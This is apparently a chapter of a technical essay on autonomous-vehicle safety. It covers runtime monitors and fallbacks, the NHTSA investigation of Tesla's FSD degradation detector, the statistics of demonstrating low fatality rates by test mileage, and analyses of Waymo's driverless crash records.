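A checker enforces only the conditions that its designers gave it. Tsai and Hariri demonstrated this in a simple highway simulator by corrupting the high-level commands, so that the car skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used up its travel budget. They ran each method 108 times. With no checker, the car completed its mission in 44% of the runs. A Simplex-style checker that checked only for collision risks and similar dangers had the same success rate and detected none of the faulty missions. Tsai and Hariri's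 own checker, which predicts whether the car can still complete its route legally, raised the success rate to 73% and roughly halved the violations of restricted areas.

Closed freeway lanes, the subject of Waymo's November recall, pose a similar problem on real roads. A car can enter an empty closed lane without coming near another vehicle, so a checker that tests only for collisions would accept the path. Waymo's onboard layer also tests paths against traffic laws, but this helps only if the software recognises that the lane is closed.

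The experiment did not introduce perception errors, which are the greater difficulty for a learned component. If the network misses the stopped truck, a checker that uses the same list of objects treats the lane as empty and accepts every command. To overrule the planner in that situation, the checker needs a second source of information about the road.

### A fallback for perception

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany that has such a source. Several perception networks work in parallel, and a "function monitor" compares their lists of objects. It checks only objects inside a safe zone around the car, so a disagreement about a distant parked van causes no alarm. The zone's size depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. If the networks differ by more than the tolerance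 set in a hazard analysis, a voting step excludes the network that disagrees and merges the others' lists.

An anomaly monitor, which can be an autoencoder or a similar network, flags unfamiliar camera images. Its alarm is meant to switch the car from the learned networks to ordinary rule-based software. That software clusters lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. This gives a cruder picture of the road, but the car can use it to continue under restrictions or make a controlled stop. If the car can't resolve the problem, a remote operator can change its driving mode, stop it, drive it or send someone to help.

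The researchers tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. To test the function monitor, they fixed a poster of a car to a box and stood the box in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network detected some points but did not label them. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. Only two networks were running, so a majority vote could not decide which was right. Stopping was still sensible because a real box was in the way.

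In the anomaly monitor's test, a person lay on the road. The training data contained no one in that position, so the monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. The researchers then retrained the perception network on the recording and repeated the scene. This time the network recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor raised no alarm. This shows that recording and retraining works, but success on a scene the network has just learned is little evidence that it would recognise a person lying in a different position on another road.

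Aslam and colleagues call their vehicle testing extensive, yet they report only these two staged scenes, with no miss rate, false-alarm rate or reaction time. They acknowledge that the evaluation was qualitative and that they had not validated the switch to the rule-based software. Both tests ended in an emergency stop, which is the easiest response to build. They did not test the more ambitious part of the design, which is to keep driving safely on the rule-based software. The person on the road would be a good test, because someone lying down may not fit the cylinder that the software uses for pedestrians.

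### Tesla's degradation detector

NHTSA is investigating an alleged defect in a Tesla driver-assistance system, whose monitor may have been too slow in ordinary traffic. The agency has not yet decided whether the defect exists.

Teslas used to have a front radar. In its reply to an earlier investigation, Tesla said its collision warning and automatic emergency braking used both radar and camera signals. In mid-2021, it began moving to cameras alone. According to NHTSA, Tesla developed the degradation detector as part of that change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

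Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), which is strongly critical of Tesla, quotes messages in which Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, defended the decision by arguing that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful signal. He accepted, though, that cameras with a high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. His argument has some merit, since a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. But even a radar too noisy to steer by might be good enough to warn that the cameras have missed a large vehicle.

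On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD in poor visibility was in a fatal crash. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the victim was a pedestrian. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 that October, after four reported crashes. By March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

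Besides the nine crashes, Tesla's files showed others in similar surroundings in which the detector also gave a late alert or none. NHTSA found that in each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Poor visibility probably caused both the perception network and the monitor to fail.

An alert immediately before impact does little good. A driver alerted one second before impact at 30 metres per second is 30 metres from the obstacle, and even if she brakes instantly, she hits it at 23 metres per second. NHTSA's summaries don't give the speeds or warning times in the nine crashes, so they don't show how much earlier the alerts needed to come.

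Tesla estimated that its update may have affected three of the nine crashes, which implies that it would have made no difference to the other six. Even in those three, the update might not have prevented the crash. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an Engineering Analysis (EA26002) and stated that its concerns covered the detector both as Tesla first deployed it and after the update. NHTSA must complete this step before it can seek a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

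The number of vehicles under investigation rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million, partly because the analysis includes newer model years. NHTSA is examining six more incidents. The true number of relevant crashes may be higher, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, several of which cover the quantities in the time budget. Tesla has to state how long the system takes to recognise that its view has become obscured, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. Another request covers drivers' reaction times. Together, these figures would give the delay $t$. NHTSA also asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, which would give the distance $d$. With both figures, investigators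 could calculate how fast a car can go in each condition and still warn its driver in time.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. An alert without a chime may annoy drivers less when it is false, but a driver who is looking away is less likely to notice it. NHTSA requests any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

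One request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek hasn't seen the document but, based on its title, is almost certain that it shows radar detecting situations that cameras miss.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla claimed that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The name suggests that the network uses the camera chip's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture, which could preserve detail in very bright areas. It couldn't restore light blocked by dust or fog, and NHTSA's concerns include airborne dust as well as glare. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. In a July letter, NHTSA asked for a technical description, test results and an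 assessment of whether the technique would have improved detection in each crash.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon counting and the radar document, to 23 September. The answer to the request for detection and alert times was still due in August. Neither Tesla's answers nor a recall decision appears to have become public by late November 2026.

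Tesla has continued to change the software. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes for a version that began to reach selected customers on 21 November. The notes list improved speed handling in bad weather and less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles, but give no figures for either change. If the cars now slow down more in fog, drivers will have more time to react, but looser monitoring could offset this by letting them pay less attention.

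### The cost of stopping

A manufacturer could avoid late alarms by making the monitor more sensitive, but the vehicle would then brake needlessly more often. NHTSA also asked about this trade-off in its July letter, which requires Tesla to list the changes it made to reduce false braking in poor visibility and to state whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards.

On the day of that letter, NHTSA closed an investigation it had opened in 2022 into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This is some evidence that brief needless braking does less harm than a missed hazard, at least when a driver can press the accelerator. It doesn't show that a full stop by a driverless car is equally harmless.

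The time budget also applies to the traffic behind. If a driverless car stops in its lane in fog with 60 metres of visibility, a driver following at 30 metres per second with a one-second reaction time can't stop in time either, and hits it at 52 mph. The stop has then caused a collision in order to protect the passengers from an obstacle that may not exist. On a quiet street at 20 mph, the same stop might only irritate the people behind.

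Pulling onto the shoulder is usually better, but the car has to perceive the next lane and the shoulder to do it, and the alarm may have come because that perception is unreliable. A rear-facing radar or a separate rule-based lidar path could help if the cause of the alarm hasn't affected it too. The car also needs brakes, steering and power that work long enough to finish the manoeuvre, so the fallback can't depend on the part that has failed.

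False alarms make it harder to choose a response. Even a monitor that raised only one false alarm every 29 hours of driving would raise about 345 a day in a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day. If every alarm led to a stop in a live lane, the monitor could easily create more danger than it prevented. A graded response is more practical. The car slows down on weak evidence and stops only if the evidence grows stronger or the danger is close.

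Many cars can also stop at once for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at dark intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. The power cut produced so many requests at once that some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Requesting confirmation is reasonable for a single car, but a company running a fleet needs either enough remote staff to respond when most of its cars send requests at the same time, or cars that can clear the intersection without a reply.

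## How many miles it takes to demonstrate a low failure rate

Monitors miss some errors and some fallbacks start too late, so someone still has to measure how often the whole vehicle fails. Driving it and counting the failures works for minor collisions, which are common, but deaths are so rare that measuring their rate this way takes hundreds of millions of miles.

### A test with no failures

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and one death makes another neither more nor less likely. The number of deaths in $n$ miles then follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly $k$ deaths as

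$$P(k) = \frac{(\lambda n)^k e^{-\lambda n}}{k!}$$

The probability of no deaths at all is therefore $e^{-\lambda n}$.

In a zero-failure test, the tester chooses the highest acceptable rate, $\lambda_0$, and drives until a fleet that bad would probably have killed someone. If $C$ is the confidence level, a fleet at the rate $\lambda_0$ should have a chance of only $1-C$ of getting that far without a death. Setting $e^{-\lambda_0 n}$ equal to $1-C$ and solving for the distance gives

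$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{\lambda_0}$$

At 95% confidence, $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996, so the test takes about three divided by the rate.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. Dividing 2.996 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

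The required distance depends on the confidence level. It is 422 million miles at 99% confidence and 64 million at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components.

A 95% confidence level means that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing the test by driving 275 million miles without a death. It does not mean that a fleet that passes is 95% likely to be safer than human drivers. Fleets that are safer than human drivers often fail too. A fleet with half the human death rate has a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance.

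The formula also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the claim covers. Driving without failures on dry freeways is little evidence of safety on snowy streets. The human death rate used as the benchmark has a similar problem because it includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. Kalra and Paddock point out that excluding motorcycles would lower the human rate and so lengthen the test.

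### When someone dies during the test

A death during the test doesn't prove that the fleet is worse than human drivers, but it does raise the distance required. If the tester is willing to accept one death, a fleet at the rate $\lambda_0$ can pass with either no deaths or one, so the two probabilities together must equal 5%. Writing $m$ for the expected number of deaths, $\lambda_0 n$, this gives

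$$e^{-m}(1+m) = 0.05$$

The solution is $m$ = 4.74, and dividing by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 435 million miles. Allowing two deaths raises the distance to 578 million miles, and allowing three raises it to 711 million.

A developer has to choose the test mileage and the number of deaths allowed before the test starts. If a developer plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, has one, and only then extends the test to 435 million miles, a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers can pass in two ways. It can have no deaths in the first 275 million miles, or one death in 435 million. This raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

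### Estimating the rate and beating human drivers

Passing a zero-failure test shows that the death rate is probably below a limit, but estimating the rate requires observing deaths. If a fleet causes $x$ deaths, the count has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{x}$, so the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{x}$, or $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ as a share of the count. For that share to be 20%, $x$ must be (1.96/0.2)², which is 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles, which the fleet of 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive.

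The question most people care about is whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose that they are 20% safer, with a true rate $\lambda_1$ of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock give two distances for showing that this fleet beats the human rate with 95% confidence: 5 billion miles and 11 billion miles. Both come from the same formula:

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645 + z}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

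The value of $z$ depends on the statistical power, which is the chance that the test will detect a real improvement. With 50% power, $z$ is 0 and the distance is 5.0 billion miles. With 80% power, $z$ is 0.842 and the distance is 11.3 billion miles. Anyone who quotes the 5 billion figure should add that a fleet that is 20% safer would still fail the test half the time.

On average, such a fleet would kill about 99 people in 11.3 billion miles, while human drivers at the 2013 rate would kill about 124. Nobody can run that test before release, because driving that many miles would amount to releasing the cars and waiting for the results.

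A smaller improvement takes even more miles to detect. For a fleet that is 5% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles. A much safer fleet needs far fewer, but their formula is unreliable in that range because it uses an approximation they recommend only when more than 30 failures are expected. For a fleet that is 80% safer, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than even a perfect fleet would need. An exact Poisson calculation gives 578 million miles, allowing up to two deaths. So if autonomous vehicles are much safer than human drivers, showing that they are at least somewhat safer takes hundreds of millions of miles rather than billions.

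Injuries and minor crashes happen more often than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to demonstrate a low rate of them. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for three human benchmarks, all at 95% confidence.

| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
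| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A fleet 20% safer than the benchmark beats it, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's driverless cars have since covered more than 200 million miles, which exceeds every figure in the last two columns. But the human benchmark is uncertain because drivers leave many crashes unreported. Kalra and Paddock cite one estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported, compared with 25% of injuries. A fleet with few minor crashes may also have a high death rate if its rare failures happen at high speed.

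The death rate from human driving also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer to crash in. A test that takes decades would end up comparing autonomous vehicles with drivers and cars from decades earlier.

### The older argument from aircraft software

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, had already reached a similar conclusion about aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system whose probability of failing during a 10-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the average wait for the first failure is a million hours, or 114 years.

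Even after that wait, a single failure would give only a rough idea of the rate. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence would take three times as long, about 342 years with 10,000 copies.

The target for cars is much easier to meet than the one for aircraft. At 25 mph, the death rate with human drivers is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 2,700 times the aircraft target of 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour. Cars are also cheap enough to run in large numbers. A fleet of 10,000 driving around the clock could cover 275 million miles in about 46 days. To show that cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death, which would take 12.5 years.

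Butler and Finelli's argument therefore applies less strictly to a car that only has to match human drivers. But someone has to put 10,000 cars on public roads before knowing whether they are safe.

### Why fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem

Developers fix the faults they find, so the latest version should be better than its test record suggests. A reliability growth model is meant to account for this improvement by fitting a curve to the failure records of successive versions and extrapolating it to the current one.

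Butler and Finelli applied this idea to published data on six programs. One failed on 98% of its inputs at the first stage of debugging and on 0.08% at the sixth. The fitted curve implied that each fix cut the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs a second, the aircraft target allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The program would reach that target after 23 fixes if the trend continued.

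But developers can't fix a fault until it appears. The 23rd fault would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Testing finds the common faults quickly, and after that nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults that testing hardly ever triggers.

Extrapolation can also miss a sudden rise in the failure rate, which matters even when the target is modest. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when control passed from the software to the human test driver. After correcting the models for past bias, they estimated that the cars would cover a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement.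 This estimate is useful for planning tests, but the models assume that the latest update followed the trend. If the update made the software much worse, the forecast wouldn't change until the next failure, which is too late when the failures are deaths.

A regulator could instead require the developer to fix the fault and repeat the whole test. This rule is less strict than it looks, because it disregards the failure as well as the clean driving before it. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing each 275-million-mile test, so it would probably pass at least once in 14 attempts.

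*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) gives a better rule for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to 6,636, regardless of when it happens. A failure on the first demand therefore requires 6,635 more demands, while a failure near the end of the original test requires only about 2,000 more.

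By the same reasoning, the RAND figures imply that if one death occurs, the test must total 435 million miles, including those driven before the death. Repeating the 275-million-mile test is therefore not enough if the death comes in the first 160 million miles, but a shorter test is enough if it comes later. The rule doesn't count the fix as an improvement, but it assumes that the fix doesn't introduce a worse fault. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that allowing for that possibility would require further assumptions.

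### From a crash target to a permitted error rate

To turn a limit on deaths per mile into an accuracy requirement for the perception network, engineers need to know how many decisions the network makes per mile and how often a wrong decision kills someone. They also have to leave part of the permitted death rate for failures elsewhere, such as in the planner or the brakes.

Let $\lambda$ be the permitted death rate per mile and $s$ the share of it that the developer allots to perception. Let $K$ be the number of camera frames per mile and $c$ the probability that an error in one frame leads to a death. The permitted error rate per frame is then

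$$e = \frac{s\lambda}{Kc}$$

Butler and Finelli make a similar conversion, but in their model every wrong output is a system failure, so $c$ is 1. That assumption is far too strict for a car, because the next frame corrects most single-frame errors. Some errors are also harmless, such as when the network mistakes a van for a truck but the car still stops behind it, or when it misses someone who never steps off the sidewalk. Other people also prevent some crashes, for instance by jumping out of the way.

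Suppose the permitted death rate equals the human rate, perception is allotted half of it, and the network processes 1,200 frames per mile. The table shows how strongly the results depend on $c$. The last column applies the zero-failure formula to the permitted error rate.

| Chance that an error leads to a death | Permitted error rate | Error-free driving needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
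| Certain | One frame in 220 billion | 550 million miles |
| One in 10,000 | One frame in 22 million | 55,000 miles |
| One in a million | One frame in 220,000 | 550 miles |

A test car can drive the 550 miles in the last row in a day or two, but that distance is enough only if the developer also shows that no more than one error in a million leads to a death. Showing this by counting takes about three million errors without a death. At the permitted rate of one error every 183 miles, the car would have to drive 550 million miles to collect that many, the same distance as in the first row.

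Setting a target for the network therefore reduces the driving needed only if the evidence about $c$ comes from somewhere else. Engineers might calculate which errors leave enough room to brake, or replay recorded errors in a simulator. They have to assess each kind of error separately, because an average over all errors can hide a rare kind that is often deadly.

The value of $c$ also changes when the software changes. Suppose retraining removes 90% of the network's errors, and all the removed errors were harmless. The error rate falls to a tenth, but each remaining error is ten times as likely to kill someone, so the number of deaths stays the same. A developer who kept the old value of $c$ would report a tenfold improvement in safety.

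### Errors that nobody counts

Deaths are hard to overlook, but an error that causes no harm can go uncounted. If the network misses a pedestrian and the car happens to pass her safely, the log shows no pedestrian, and no one will find the error without checking the recording.

If reviewers find a share $r$ of the errors, a clean review limits only the rate of errors they would have found. The zero-failure formula becomes

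$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{r\,e}$$

where $n$ is now the number of frames. Reviewers who find one error in five need five times as many frames. Often nobody knows $r$, and then a clean review sets no limit on the true error rate. Using a second network to label the recordings makes it possible to check more frames, but $r$ may be close to zero for the mistakes that both networks make.

Labelling is also difficult when a monitor can intervene. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how to do it for a monitor that either allows or stops a planned manoeuvre. If the monitor allowed the manoeuvre, reviewers can check what happened next. If it made the car brake, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so reviewers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked.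 That requires a model of the car and of how other road users would have reacted, and errors in the model can make the label wrong.

Salako and Muhammad's procedure counts errors only within a narrow set of conditions, such as one software version in a city on a dry day at 10 to 15 metres per second. In their invented example, the log contains 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. They acknowledge that they have no calibrated way to convert such error rates into a rate of harm for the vehicle, so they can estimate $e$ in the formula above but not $c$.

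### What prior belief can add

The mileage calculations so far use only the driving record, but engineers usually know more about a system than that. They may have verified its emergency braking, for example, or run a similar design for years. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge through a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results.

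A prior that contains no real knowledge makes almost no difference to the amount of testing required. If the assessor treats every failure probability as equally likely, the reactor test takes 4,602 failure-free demands instead of 4,603. Littlewood and Wright cite 1993 work by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini as reaching similar results. The same prior implies that after any long run without a failure, the chance of another such run of equal length is only about 50%. After 275 million miles without a death, for example, the chance of at least one death in the next 275 million would be about 50%.

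A more informative prior can shorten the test, but it is easy to abuse. When a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which an assessor can rarely justify in detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to reduce this problem. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% sure that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers." Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car.

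For a test without deaths, this worst prior allows only two possibilities. Either the car just meets the engineering goal, a death rate of $\varepsilon$, or it is just worse than the rate $p$ that the assessor wants to rule out. Any other way of being too dangerous would be easier to detect. If $\theta$ is the assessor's belief in the goal before the test, the confidence after $n$ deathless miles is at least

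$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

Let $p$ be the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, $\varepsilon$ a hundredth of that, and $\theta$ 90%. A car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. After 69 million miles without a death, the formula gives 0.893/(0.893 + 0.047), or 95%. The assessor therefore reaches 95% confidence after about a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, although this confidence and RAND's have different meanings.

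The table shows how the distance depends on the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the others follow from the formula.

| Belief before the test that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Deathless miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
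| 95% | None |

The main objection to the method is visible in the last row, where most of the final confidence comes from the prior. An assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no test, and one who starts at 90% needs 69 million miles of driving to gain five percentage points.

With the same 90% belief, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. In the worst case, a car that is "at least 100 times safer" may be nearly perfect. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that good would almost certainly not have killed anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is one of the bad ones. The size of the increase depends on this assumed limit, which no amount of driving could confirm.

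A calculation that uses the worst prior available to it can still be too optimistic if it leaves information out. Salako and Muhammad applied the method to a monitor and compared assessors who knew only that a failure had occurred with assessors who also knew whether it was a needless intervention or a missed danger. In one case, after about 900 billion correct decisions and a single failure, an assessor who knew the type of failure needed about 10¹³ more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who didn't know the type needed about a thousandth as many.

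They also examined the assumption that each decision is independent of the last. When the assessor had any doubt about this, a longer record without failures at first raised confidence but eventually lowered it. A very long run without failures could mean that the monitor is reliable, or that conditions had stayed easy and the record contains few hard cases.

Evidence for a strong prior is difficult to find. It would take 21 billion miles of driving without a death to show with 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, so the prior has to rest mainly on other evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation and, above all, verified safety subsystems with no learned components, like the simple controller in a Simplex design. They would also look at how often similar systems that passed the same checks later turned out to have faults.

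This is a reasonable basis for trusting a controller that only has to stop the car, but a weaker one for trusting the whole vehicle, because even a verified controller won't brake for a pedestrian if it relies on the network that missed her. Zhao and colleagues wrote in their 2019 paper that how to support prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from autonomous vehicles "remains an unsolved problem".

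## What the road records of driverless fleets show

Waymo publishes by far the largest record of driving with nobody at the wheel. Its public safety data hub lists 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 across Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is only 4 million miles short of the distance required by Kalra and Paddock's zero-failure test. Injury crashes are common enough for this distance to provide strong evidence about them, but deaths are too rare.

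### How the comparison works

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report their crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. Waymo's researchers take the company's crashes from those reports and compare them with police records of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the newest peer-reviewed version of this work, covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to a summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo's Safety Impact Hub applies the same methods to newer data, which anyone can download to repeat the analysis.

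Several choices behind the human benchmark affect the result. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo's researchers divide the police-reported figure by 0.68. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. They also give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, which matters because the human rate varies by place, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. They can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

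Waymo and human crash rates must also use the same unit. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the average is 1.8 vehicles per crash. Waymo's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so the right comparison is with human-driven crashed vehicles per mile. Using human crashes per mile would make Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers look 1.8 times as high as it is.

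### Results by type of crash

The table includes every crash that injured someone, whoever was at fault. The second column shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's counts and assume the human rate is known. The counts in the first and last rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Injury crashes to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
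|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

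Sampling error can't explain reductions of this size. That is true even for pedestrian crashes, of which there were only seven, because human drivers would have had about 93.

Rear-end collisions showed the least improvement and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports a separate study in which Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers. A driverless car that brakes for false alarms would be hit from behind more often, but the public data don't show why the car was braking.

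The comparison misses some of the harm from needless stops, because it includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo. If a Waymo stops in its lane and the two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash isn't included. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it favours whichever kind of driver stops unexpectedly more often.

A driverless car also has no driver who could be hurt, and it sometimes travels empty. These differences can't explain much of the improvement, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

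### Checks and criticism from outside Waymo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study covers 2021 to 2024, when the cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes from the federal reports, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. A Poisson interval on those 64 crashes gives a reduction of about 59% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own result.

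The two analyses differ more on San Francisco. Waymo's hub shows its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90%, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent rules about what counts as police-reportable may have affected the IIHS figure. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

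Insurance claims partly avoid the problem of unreported crashes because they don't depend on a police report. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

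None of these checks is fully independent. IIHS used Waymo's mileage and the crash reports that Waymo filed, and Swiss Re worked with Waymo. Even in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, an interviewee concedes that outsiders should do some of the analysis that only Waymo's researchers have done.

Critics also object to using the average driver as a benchmark. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This is a fair objection to the claim that Waymo drives better than a careful person, but a group of drivers would need an injury-crash rate 82% below average to match Waymo's. If excluding impaired and distracted drivers halved the human rate, for example, Waymo's rate would still be 64% below it.

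Comparisons with professional drivers are harder. The group Impact NYC claimed in a report that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire drivers but significantly more crashes that cause serious injury or death. Miller (2026) rejects the claim. Waymo's hub contains no New York miles, and the human rate of serious crashes varies almost fourfold among the cities it does cover, so a comparison across cities could easily mislead. Three serious crashes are also so few that the true rate could be nearly three times the observed rate.

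### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes on the hub, because the fleet hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Three recorded crashes caused serious injury or death, so the fleet has had between zero and three fatal crashes, unless a police report is missing. The Poisson bound differs for each possible count, assuming one death per fatal crash.

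| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound on deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

No row shows that the fleet matches Kalra and Paddock's human rate of 1.09, although the first row comes very close. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so one, two or three deaths would not be unusual for an equally dangerous fleet.

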